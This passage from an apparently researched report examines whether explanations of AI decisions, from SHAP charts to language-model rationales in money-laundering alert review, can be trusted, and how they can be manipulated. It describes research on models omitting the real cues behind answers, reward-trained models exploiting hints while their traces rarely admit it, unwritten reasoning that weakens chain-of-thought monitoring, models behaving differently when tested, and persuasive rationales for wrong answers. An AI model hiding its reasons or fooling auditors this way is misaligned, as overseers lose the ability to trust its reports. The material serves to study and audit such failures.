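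### Changing one concept at a time

Earlier testers often inserted single words into a text and, when a word changed the model's answer, checked whether the explanation mentioned it. According to Mayne and colleagues, Matton and colleagues (2025) generalised this to whole concepts. The tester changes one concept, such as a patient's age, wherever it appears in the input and measures the effect on the model's answers. If the effect is large, the explanations should mention the concept prominently.

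Suppose an agent closes the import firm's alert in 90 percent of runs. Removing the invoice lowers this to 80 percent, while removing the earlier closure lowers it to 35 percent. If the rationales almost always cite the invoice and almost never the earlier closure, they are wrong about the main cause. The method's main advantage over hints is that it can reveal this without any planted information.

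Mayne and colleagues cite a finding by Matton and colleagues that models are less faithful on ethical questions, and report similar results of their own. The NSG was 6.0 percent for moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8 percent for diabetes. A match between concepts and explanations is still limited evidence, because changing one concept at a time misses effects that depend on a combination. If either the invoice or the note about cash-paying traders was enough to close the alert, removing just one would not change the decision, so a rationale that correctly cited both would look wrong.

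The altered cases can also be unrealistic. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients, much as SHAP creates impossible customers when it fills in feature values independently. They avoided this by using real patients, but then two features may change at once, in which case the result cannot show which one the explanation got wrong.

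### Why the results conflict

A 25 percent acknowledgement rate and a "positive case for faithfulness" can both be accurate because the tests count different cases. The planted-cue test counts only cases in which a hint changed the answer. The simulatability test averages over ordinary cases, most of which contain no hidden influence. Its score rises with every case in which the explanation helps the predictor guess the model's answer.

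In a hypothetical set of 100 variations of the import firm's file, a predictor correctly predicts the agent's decision on 70 without the rationale and 88 with it. The NSG is therefore 60 percent, far higher than for any model that Mayne and colleagues tested. In all 12 remaining errors, the agent followed an earlier closure that its rationale never mentions, so the acknowledgement rate on those files is zero. A bank that reported only the NSG could correctly call the rationales informative, but it would miss this omission, which is their most important flaw.

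The scores also depend on the scoring method. Deciding whether a trace credits a hint requires judgment, and Young notes that three automated methods produced acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 points apart on the same 10,276 cases. Agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 for sycophancy hints, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two published faithfulness measures to choose a model's best explanations as examples for later prompts. The measures often disagreed substantially, so the choice of measure affected which explanations were selected and how much they helped.

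Findings about model size conflict for a similar reason. Size greatly affected the flip rate but mattered less than model family and training in Young's test. Mayne and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Gemma models produced better self-explanations, but they found no clear trend among proprietary models and cite Matton and colleagues for the opposite trend. Writing a good counterfactual is itself a difficult editing task. The smallest Llama model reversed its own judgment on only 3 to 6 percent of film reviews, which may reflect poor editing as much as a poor ability to identify its own criteria.

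### Training for faithful explanations

A developer cannot simply train a model on correct explanations, because nobody has a list of the true reasons for its past decisions. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, worked around this by measuring which word had the most influence on each decision. For a text x and the model's answer y, the influence of a word w is

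I(w) = p(y | x) − p(y | x with w blanked out)

This is the same idea as the removal effects for the import firm's score. Doi and colleagues then trained two versions of Tulu 2, an older open model, on 50,000 explanations built from the most influential words. They tested three styles of explanation by checking whether the edit each one implied changed the model's answer. These are the success rates when the task was judging the sentiment of short messages.

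| Explanation | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the most important word | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank that word out | 10.2% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Change a word to reverse the answer | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |

7B and 13B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters. Across three tasks, 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style improved and three got worse. Training on the tasks' correct answers instead had little or no benefit in most cases, so the gains did not come from extra practice at the tasks. Training in one style also improved the others, which suggests the models learned more than a fixed format.

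The final rates look low partly because often no single word can change the answer. When the smaller model had to name a word, even the explanations that Doi and colleagues built for training passed only 34 percent of the time, so 30 percent after training is close to what the method could achieve. Removing one word would be an even weaker test for an alert file with dozens of documents.

Other kinds of training have had smaller or less certain effects. Young reports that Chen, Benton and colleagues found that rewarding models for correct answers made their traces only modestly more faithful, and that the improvement levelled off. In a related experiment, rewards led the models to exploit hints more often, but their traces mentioned this less than 2 percent of the time. Mayne and colleagues tested the open model Olmo 3 at successive stages of training and found signs that explanations become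 more faithful in the later stages, after the model has learned to predict text.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a more direct approach, which rewards a model when its reasoning trace is informative about its output. Bakker and Anwar measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. The measure needs neither human labels nor a second model to judge the trace. They tried the method on three models whose traces had deliberately been made less useful, for example by compressing them, and monitoring improved in all three. The method also made traces and outputs more consistent in models with ordinary traces.

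Consistency between the written reasoning and the decision would help an analyst catch an agent that argues for escalation and then closes the alert, but it does not guarantee that the reasoning contains the real cause. A trace that ends with "the invoice settles this, so the alert can be closed" strongly predicts the disposition, whether the agent relied on the invoice or on the earlier closure.

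### Reasoning that the model does not write down

Better traces help only if the model does the relevant reasoning in them. In *Think Fast*, Gould, Ward and colleagues measured how much models can do without a trace by requiring immediate answers to more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, including maths, coding and strategic reasoning. They expressed the results as a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time.

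The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the same ability in the tests behind its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had reached problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

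*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately tested the model on the *Think Fast* questions and estimated that its time horizon is likely between 15 and 40 minutes. It gives AISI's estimate as 30 minutes, not 40. The exact figure is hard to determine because Astra answers almost all of these questions correctly, but either 30 or 40 minutes is far ahead of expectations. The median forecast in *Think Fast*, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

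OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i) )

Here p(i) is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a text with N tokens. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity can reason better without writing anything down, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. It also mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly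 before producing a token.

Developers aim for lower perplexity in pretraining, so unwritten reasoning will probably keep improving without anyone intending it. That would weaken one argument for relying on traces, which is that a model has to write down its steps to solve a hard problem. An analyst might need 20 minutes to weigh the import firm's deposits, invoice and earlier alert. Minutes of competition maths do not convert directly into minutes of alert review, but a bank can no longer assume that such a decision is too complicated for an agent to make before its trace begins. Measuring this ability does not show how often a model uses it when it has room to write, and OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model.

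### How far the results apply to alert review

None of these experiments tested an agent on money-laundering alerts. The quiz results show that a model can follow a cue without naming it. This is likely true of an agent too, but the rates probably do not carry over. A quiz question has one correct option, and the hint is plainly separate from the evidence. In the import firm's file, an earlier closure is legitimate evidence that an analyst would normally mention. An agent that has learned from analysts' notes might therefore acknowledge the closure more often than the models acknowledged Young's consistency hints, or it might omit the closure for the same reason those models omitted the hints.

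The patient and customer records that Mayne and colleagues used resemble a scoring model's features more than a full case file. Each record gave the model all the facts and only two possible answers. An agent chooses what to look up, so its rationale would have to help a reader predict both what it looks up and what it concludes.

Even the NSG becomes harder to use when one disposition is much more common than the others. If an agent closes 95 percent of the files in a test, a predictor that always guesses "close" is right 95 percent of the time, which leaves only 5 points to gain. One extra point of accuracy then adds 20 points to the NSG, so a few unusual files can determine the result. Mayne and colleagues kept the outcomes in their test cases balanced, and a bank would similarly need to include enough of the files its agent escalates.

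The film reviews and short messages are even less like alert review, and the models that Kalyvas and colleagues and Doi and colleagues tested are old and small by current standards. Newer models would probably write better counterfactuals, but it is less clear that they would give better reasons when their instructions favour one outcome. The simulatability tests gave the models no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold if there were one. An instruction to clear the backlog could create such an incentive, because a rationale that cited the backlog as the reason for closing the import firm's alert would fail a quality check.

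## SHAP values and self-explanations of the same language model

A language model can also replace the scoring model. A bank writes a customer's features into a prompt and asks for a probability, without training the model on past cases. The bank can then explain that probability by running the model on altered prompts to compute SHAP values, or by asking the model how each feature affects the probability. Researchers have compared the two methods on loans, bankruptcies and expired licences, but not on money-laundering alerts.

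### Two studies of financial records

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used about 396,000 loans from the lending platform LendingClub, each with 21 features such as income, interest rate and the lender's risk grade. They asked three open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for the probability that a borrower would repay in full. For comparison, they trained LightGBM, a gradient boosting program, on the same data. They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random repaid loan above a random default, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. LightGBM reached 0.73 and the language models 0.61 to 0.67.

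In SHAP values computed for 250 loans, a higher interest rate raised the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM but lowered it in all three language models. LightGBM's result looks odd, but the interest rate carries much of the same information as the lender's grade, and SHAP can divide credit strangely between such features. When asked about the borrower's debt-to-income ratio, all three language models answered that it makes repayment less likely. But Gemma-2-9B's SHAP values for the ratio were positive when the ratio was high, which contradicts its answer.

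AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, extended the comparison to every numerical feature in three datasets, using four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The datasets covered 7,027 Polish companies (3.9 percent went bankrupt), 79,206 loan applications, and 23,001 licensed finance employees in Hong Kong (2.1 percent did not renew their licence).

One prompt listed a record's features with their values, and the model had to return only a probability. Another named a single feature without its value, followed by the question "What impact do you think this feature will have on the classification task?" The model had to answer "positive", "neutral" or "negative". In a variant of this prompt, it also had to give a brief explanation.

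SHAP gives a feature a number for each record, while the model gives one word for the feature across the whole dataset. To compare them, AlMarri and colleagues correlated the feature's values with its SHAP values across 250 records. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as positive, one below −0.1 as negative and the rest as neutral. The table shows how often this label matched the model's answer, averaged over the three datasets. Random guessing would match 33 percent of the time.

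| Model | Answer only | Answer with explanation | Matches with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% | 27 of 47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% | 21 of 47 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% | 16 of 47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% | 14 of 47 |

Gemma did clearly better than guessing, but Qwen did not. AlMarri and colleagues describe the benefit of requesting an explanation as moderate but consistent. This overstates the consistency, since agreement rose in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset and fell in four.

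They also compared the language models' SHAP values with LightGBM's. On a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, the average agreement was 0.04 for bankruptcy, 0.15 for loans and −0.19 for licences. The direction of a feature's effect matched 55 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A faithful account of one model need not fit another, so these results are not evidence against the self-explanations. But a bank could not replace its boosted model with one of these language models and keep using the old SHAP charts. Training seems to narrow the gap. In *TabSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) found a rank correlation of about 0.65 between a boosted model and an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on the same income data.

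### Does the disagreement show that the self-explanations are wrong?

The question about a feature mentions no customer, so the model answers it in general terms. An analyst reviewing the import firm's file needs to know how the age of the firm's account, five months, affected this score. A model could answer the general question correctly and still misdescribe the firm's case, or the reverse.

The word "positive" is also ambiguous. In the December study's two illustrations, both from the bankruptcy data, a model called its most important feature "positive" while the SHAP values were strongly negative. "Positive" there should mean that the feature makes bankruptcy more likely. A model that took it to mean "good for the company" would give the wrong answer about profits even if it correctly gave profitable companies a lower risk, so some of the disagreement may come from the wording. Asking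 whether higher values raise or lower the probability of bankruptcy would have been a clearer test.

The correlation rule loses information too. If a model assigns high risk to both very new and very old accounts, the correlation can be near zero, and the rule labels account age neutral even though it matters a great deal. The rule also ignores the size of SHAP values, so a feature whose values are tiny but rise steadily counts as positive, just as the most important feature might. Unimportant features cannot account for all the mismatches, however, because many occurred among the top three features. With 250 records, a feature with no real trend would also fall outside the neutral band by chance about one time in nine.

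SHAP is an uncertain standard of comparison here. AlMarri and colleagues used five average records as the baseline and revealed the features in only four random orders, and they acknowledge that other choices could change the values. Averaging over 250 records reduces the noise from so few orders, but it cannot correct for an unsuitable baseline.

The models also predicted poorly. On the licence data, Llama and Qwen ranked employees worse than chance, with ROC-AUCs of 0.44 and 0.43. Llama's best agreement with SHAP, nine of 15 features, came on the same task, so poor predictions don't necessarily make a model's self-explanations worse. However, SHAP has little to measure when a model's output barely changes.

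AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models answer from associations with feature names, such as "cash" or "profit", instead of the relationships that SHAP captures. This is plausible when the question contains only a feature's name. But the models were not trained on these datasets, so their predictions must also depend heavily on such associations. It is therefore unclear why the same associations would point in opposite directions in the answer and the prediction. Perhaps they differ because a prediction also depends on the feature's value and the other features.

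They propose four checks that need no retraining:

- replace feature names with neutral labels such as f1 and f2;
- vary the order, punctuation and descriptions of the features;
- report agreement beyond chance, for example with Cohen's kappa;
- randomise labels or features and check that the explanations break down.

Kappa is the easiest to add and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If half the features have a positive effect and a model answers "positive" every time, it agrees with SHAP 50 percent of the time, but its kappa is zero.

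Neutral labels are less suitable for an untrained classifier. A prompt with "f1: 9" omits the fact that the import firm made nine deposits just under $10,000, so the prediction would change along with the explanation. Swapping two feature names might be more informative, because a tester could see whether the score and the stated effect both follow the name. AlMarri and colleagues list anti-money-laundering work among the uses for which banks should not deploy such models without safeguards.

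### Larger models and questions about one case

Larger models can report their own criteria to some extent. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini make 100 choices on behalf of each of 100 characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer. Logistic regression on the choices estimated the weight each model placed on each attribute. The models' reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini. Training the models to report their weights raised these correlations to 0.71 and 0.70. As in the studies by AlMarri and colleagues, though, the weights describe a series of decisions rather than an individual decision.

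Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, examined explanations of individual decisions. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B decided whether two records described the same thing, as a bank does when it checks for duplicate customers. In the same answer, each model scored how much each field had contributed to its decision. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring fields first and measured how quickly matching accuracy fell. They reported the area under the accuracy curve, which is smaller when accuracy falls faster, so a lower figure means a more faithful explanation.

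The models' own scores for whole fields were between 0.15 and 0.32, while methods that reran the model on altered records stayed below 0.1. The test favours the rerunning methods somewhat because it also works by changing the input. The self-explanations also varied with the prompt. For Claude and Llama, two prompts often produced field rankings with a correlation of only 0 to 0.5. Claude's scores were far less faithful when its matching decision was wrong, unless the prompt included worked examples. At a bank, faithful explanations would be most useful for wrongly closed alerts.

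Teofili and colleagues also asked each model 20 times how it had calculated its scores. ChatGPT-5's answers mostly described a formal run of LIME, including the formula for the closeness weights, though several described the numbers as "illustrative placeholders". ChatGPT-5 had produced the scores in one response, without the repeated model runs that LIME requires. Claude's answers described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and stated that it had not run the method. An agent could likewise put a table of feature shares in the import firm's case file, and an analyst might easily mistake it for a SHAP chart.

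### The cost of SHAP on a language model

Each output from a language model is slow and expensive compared with a pass through decision trees. For the permutation sampling that AlMarri and colleagues used, the approximate number of calls is

calls = K × T × (M + 1) × B

where K is the number of records, T the number of random orders, M the number of features and B the number of baseline records. With 21 features, four orders and five baseline records, one case takes 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls. Explaining 250 cases takes 110,000, and the December study's twelve combinations of model and dataset took about 1.32 million. By their estimate, KernelSHAP would have needed about 2,205 calls per case.

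Testing an agent takes more model calls because each review involves several. Suppose its review of the import firm takes five calls, one for each of four tool requests and one for the disposition and rationale. If a tester divides the evidence into 21 items and keeps the other settings, 440 reviews take 2,200 calls. Deleting items instead of trying five stand-ins for each cuts this to 440 calls, but repeating each review ten times to allow for differences between runs raises the total to 4,400. A bank with 1,000 alerts a day would need 4.4 million calls a day to test them all, compared with 5,000 for the reviews themselves. Testing a sample of 50 alerts a month would take 220,000 calls a month.

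Randomness can also stop the shares from adding up to the total. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the shares add up only because each intermediate output is added once and subtracted once. If the program reruns the model each time, the two outputs can differ and no longer cancel. Storing the first output for each combination of evidence and reusing it restores the correct sum, but doesn't make that output more representative. If an agent closes the alert in 70 percent of runs on some combination of evidence, a single run records either a closure or an escalation, and even ten runs estimate the rate with a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

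A model's self-explanations can reduce the number of fields that a rerunning method has to test. Teofili and colleagues' program collects the fields that a model ranks highest under three different prompts, then applies a rerunning method only to those. It was almost as faithful as the full method and used one to two orders of magnitude fewer tokens. In alert review, however, a model may leave out its real reason under every prompt, so if the agent never mentions the earlier closure, the program might never test it.

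### From features to words and documents

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) applies the idea to the words of a prompt. It deletes some of the words, has the model answer again and measures how closely the new wording matches the original. A word's score is the average similarity with the word present minus the average with it absent. This only approximates a Shapley value. For the import firm's three features, the same subtraction gives 2.40, 1.80 and 0.35, close to the exact shares of 2.42, 1.82 and 0.37. However, the approximate scores add up to 4.55 instead of 4.6.

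Similarity of wording is a poor way to compare alert rationales, because two rationales can share almost every sentence and still reach opposite dispositions. Single words or digits are also too small a unit to remove from the input. Deleting the "9" from "account age: 59 months" could change the account's age to 5 months instead of hiding it.

TabSHAP avoids both problems by deleting a whole field, name and value together, and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. In Chaudhary and colleagues' tests, deleting fields in the order TabSHAP ranked them reduced the model's confidence faster than deleting them at random. But its scores measure only how far the probabilities moved, so they could identify account age as important without showing whether it pushed the model towards closing or escalating the alert.

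Documents are a more natural unit for an alert file. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for retrieved documents with about ten model calls per document, so eight documents take 80 calls instead of 256. The paper acknowledges that its calculation treats documents as independent, which is unrealistic when they come from one search and overlap.

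Shapley shares can hide how two documents work together. Suppose the agent closes the import firm's alert if it has either the invoice or the note about cash-paying traders. Each document gets half the credit, although removing just one changes nothing. If the agent instead needs both documents, each still gets half the credit, but removing either one prevents the closure. An examiner would want to distinguish these two cases, so a bank also needs to measure the effect of removing each document. This takes only one extra review per document, not counting repeated runs.

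Other programs make fewer model calls by asking a language model to judge the sources. *MaxShapley* (2025) has a model break an answer into key points and score how relevant each source is to each point. These scores can show that the invoice supports the rationale, but not that it caused the closure. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) makes similar distinctions in its scheme for recording an agent's work. The scheme separates evidence that was available from evidence the agent used, and citing a source from the source actually supporting the claim.

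### Removing evidence that an agent can find again

Unlike a scoring model's feature, an invoice has no obvious baseline value. A tester could delete it, replace it with an invoice for a different amount, or have the tool report that no document exists, and each change could affect the agent's actions differently. If the tester deletes the invoice from only one search result, the agent may find it by searching again and reach the same disposition, even though it relied on the invoice. To test whether the agent needed the invoice, the tester has to hide it from every tool for the whole review.

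Switching off an entire tool prevents the agent from fetching the invoice again, but it also hides every other document that tool provides. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) computed Shapley values for tools this way, using about 130 runs for eight tools. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the similarity of GPT-4o-mini's answers to the originals by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. The tasks were simple, such as using a calculator for a sum. At the same sampling rate, 20 tools would need more than half a million runs.

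A document can also matter because of what it leads the agent to look up. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted one passage at a time from what a search agent had read and reran the rest of its search. In one case, the question was which party the sixth governor of Hawaii belonged to. One passage didn't give the party, but it gave the name that the agent needed for its next search. Across 23,322 deletions, the effect of removing a passage was almost uncorrelated (−0.026) with how much the passage helped a model that read it alone. For the import firm, a customer record with the foreign company's former name could lead the agent to the invoice.

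About 36 percent of the passages didn't help on their own, but removing them made the search worse. That figure probably overstates how many passages were essential. Deleting a passage slightly improved the final answer on average, which suggests that some of the effects came from the search taking a different path. The agent was also a small model, with 7 billion parameters.

A tester can have the agent redo one step and continue from there, instead of deleting evidence. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) combined this with Shapley values to divide responsibility among steps. In an artificial example where two steps had to go wrong together, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal split. One difficulty is that redoing an early step also redoes every random choice after it.

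*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows that measuring a step's effect by rerunning the agent from that step can be misleading. In a four-step example, an idle first step had the same measured effect as the decisive retrieval that followed it, because repeating the idle step also repeated the retrieval. Reusing the original random draws for the later steps correctly reduced the idle step's effect to zero. But in about one run in ten, the decisive retrieval's effect also came out as zero, because its direct effect and its effect through a later step cancelled out. So a result of zero for the invoice would not prove that the agent ignored it.

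In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) reveal an agent's recorded history one item at a time, without rerunning the agent, and measure how much each item raises the log-probability of the action the agent took. In one of their eight constructed cases, an agent issued a refund after being asked only about a late delivery. The method traced this to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had received high ratings. An earlier closure might influence the import firm's review in a similar way. The method needs only one probability per item, but the bank must have access to the model's probabilities.

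Suppose the probability of closing the import firm's alert changes as follows.

| Item revealed | Probability of "close" | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 30% | – |
| Transactions | 10% | −1.10 |
| Note about cash-paying traders | 40% | 1.39 |
| Earlier closure | 80% | 0.69 |
| Invoice | 85% | 0.06 |

The invoice's gain may be small because the agent opened it last, when it was already likely to close the alert. The table shows gains for only one order of revealing the evidence. If the invoice alone would also have raised the probability from 10 to 80 percent, revealing it straight after the transactions would have given it a gain of 2.08, the largest in the table.

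## How each kind of explanation can be manipulated

Someone always has to choose the baseline, the grouping of features or the point at which an agent writes its reason. These choices can make an explanation misleading by accident, but someone can also make them deliberately to mislead.

A vendor that sells the bank its scoring model might want to hide that the score depends on the owner's nationality. The vendor controls the model, the features and often the program that explains the scores. A bank facing an examination might want a hastily closed alert to look carefully reviewed, and it controls the baseline, the chart, the agent's instructions and what it keeps in the case file. The language model's developer decides what kind of writing the training rewards. The import firm's owner controls only the transactions and documents that the bank sees.

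*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that an explanation can build trust only if someone can test it and the provider expects to keep dealing with that person. Banks deal with examiners repeatedly, so a bank risks more by lying to an examiner than a lender does by lying to an applicant it will never hear from again. The testing condition is harder to meet because a complicated model has no single correct explanation, so a provider can pick the most convenient of several defensible ones without stating anything false.

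### A model that behaves differently when tested

SHAP and LIME score altered versions of a customer, many of which could not exist. If a model can distinguish these artificial cases from real customers, it can apply a different rule to each group. The explanation then mostly describes the rule for artificial cases.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, demonstrated this on data about 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. They started with deliberately biased models that decided only by race or, for the loans, by gender. They then built a combined model e:

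e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if x looks artificial

Here f is the biased model and ψ is a harmless one that uses an unrelated feature. The table shows how often the unrelated feature replaced race or gender at the top of the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built to deceive SHAP made the same decision as the biased model on real cases.

| Data | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Same decisions (SHAP version) |
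|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless model used two features instead of one. The deception then succeeded for only 67 percent of defendants and 71 percent of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's local accuracy property, which tends to spread credit over several features when no single one explains the output.

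The models built to deceive LIME always made the same decisions as the biased models, but those built to deceive SHAP made different decisions on 9 to 25 percent of real cases. A vendor that used this method to deceive SHAP about an alert model would therefore change which customers the model flags, which a bank might notice.

The disguise also affects only the explanation. The biased model for defendants still decided by race, so counting its decisions by race would have exposed the bias. A bank could similarly compare the scores of real customers who differ in nationality but are otherwise alike. The comparison would be less conclusive if nationality had only a small effect on the score.

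Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for using acceptable explanations to cover up an unfair model. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), fairwashing is possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model directly.

### Defences and their limits

One defence is to make the altered cases more realistic, so that a model cannot easily recognise them. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes two ways to do this. Focused sampling uses data generators to produce the altered cases. The other method replaces missing features with knockoffs, synthetic values that preserve the statistical relationships between features. With either method, the import firm's nine large deposits would rarely appear next to a tiny cash total.

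However, filling in realistic values makes SHAP more like its conditional version, which can credit a feature the model never uses. A bank that adopts this defence may make deliberate deception harder but accidental errors more likely.

*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) looks for signs that a model treats altered cases abnormally, then corrects the explanation. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because its altered cases are more realistic. But the paper warns that manipulation is hard to detect when it is infrequent, as it would be if a vendor disguised the scores of only a few customers.

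In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) first repeated the experiment on defendants and got nearly identical results. They measured how well the hidden detector recognised artificial cases using the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. LIME withstood the manipulation until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75 and then failed abruptly, while SHAP weakened gradually from about 0.5.

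Chauhan and colleagues' defence multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combination's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME's. They tested it only against detectors built to defeat LIME or SHAP, not against one built to defeat the combination, and acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison. They also did not test how well the combination explains a model that has not been manipulated.

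Multiplying LIME and SHAP values also causes problems. Two negative values have a positive product, so a feature that lowered the import firm's score could appear to have raised it. If either value is zero, the product is zero too. In one example from Slack and colleagues, the LIME coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0.0, so multiplying would hide race whatever its SHAP value.

### Whether TreeSHAP is exposed

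Slack and colleagues tested KernelSHAP, which queries a model from outside. TreeSHAP reads the decision trees themselves, and its exposure depends on the version.

The interventional version fills in missing features independently, as *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes, so it relies on artificial cases as KernelSHAP does. To exploit this, a vendor would have to build the detector and both rules into the trees. The method does not prevent this, but it seems harder than adding separate code around a model, and it leaves evidence in a file that an examiner can inspect.

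The path-dependent version, which weights branches by the training cases that followed them, has a different weakness because its shares depend on how the trees are arranged as well as on the scores they produce. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), from researchers at Discover Financial Services, describes two trees that return the same output for every case but split on their two features in opposite orders. For 27 percent of cases, the paper's numbers give these shares.

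| Calculation | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1, path-dependent | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Tree 2, path-dependent | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Either tree, interventional | −0.395 | −0.345 |

Each row sums to −0.740, but the path-dependent version ranks the features differently for the two trees. The trees fit the data almost equally well, so ordinary training could produce either. A developer who preferred one chart could keep the tree that produces it without changing any customer's score.

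### Choosing the baseline

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022), in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, manipulated the reference data without changing the model. In their scenario, an auditor wants to know whether a model treats two groups differently because of a sensitive feature. For privacy, the company sends samples of 200 cases instead of all its data. It selects reference cases that make the sensitive feature's share small, while keeping the model's outputs for the sample similar to those for the full data.

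Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks on four datasets. The sensitive feature's share typically shrank by about 90 percent in the datasets of criminal defendants and of 41,175 customers of a Portuguese bank, and by about half in the other two. The auditor's statistical tests consistently failed to detect the selection. The attacks on the bank dataset and one other used TreeSHAP, so TreeSHAP is clearly exposed to this kind of manipulation.

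These were average shares for whole groups, but a chart for one customer has the same weakness because each share is an average over reference customers. The import firm's account age has a share of 0.37 against the general baseline and zero against other five-month-old accounts. If the bank replaced half the baseline with five-month-old accounts, the share would fall to about 0.19. An examiner who recomputed it from the same reference data would also get 0.19, and would have to draw a separate set of reference customers to detect the replacement.

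### Regrouping features and shortening the chart

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, kept a model fixed and replaced people's exact ages with age ranges before running SHAP. For one person in US income data, age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth after their unusual age became part of a range that many people share. In data on public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

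Hwang and colleagues counted an altered explanation as faithful if its shares still added up to the same yes-or-no outcome. At least 88 percent of the explanations that grouped ages into ranges met this test, as did about 98 percent or more of those that merged racial categories.

A bank can check more strictly by comparing the total with the exact score. Suppose someone replaces the import firm's account age of five months with "under ten years", and the model treats this as an average age. Account age then gets a share of zero, the deposits 2.25 and the outflow 1.75. These shares and the starting value of −4.0 add up to 0.0, or 50 percent, but the recorded score is 0.6, or 65 percent. The mismatch shows that the chart and the recorded score are based on different customer data.

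This check would not detect a bank that ran several explanation methods and filed the result it liked best. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Unless the bank had committed to one method beforehand, the case file would contain no sign that it had tried others.

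Leaving features off the chart is even easier. A chart of the import firm's top two features would show the deposits and the fast outflow, which account for 92 percent of the score's rise. Both numbers would be correct, but the chart would leave out account age, without which the firm would not have reached the 60 percent alert cut-off. Shortening the chart also works well with regrouping, because a feature that regrouping moves from first to fifth disappears from a top-three list. Adding one bar for the total of all other features would at least show how much is missing.

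### Rationales written to order

A bank can get a misleading rationale simply by asking a language model to defend a disposition that someone has already chosen. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had older models argue for the second-best answers to 500 common-sense questions. People rated how convincing each answer was from 1 to 5, before and after reading the argument. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

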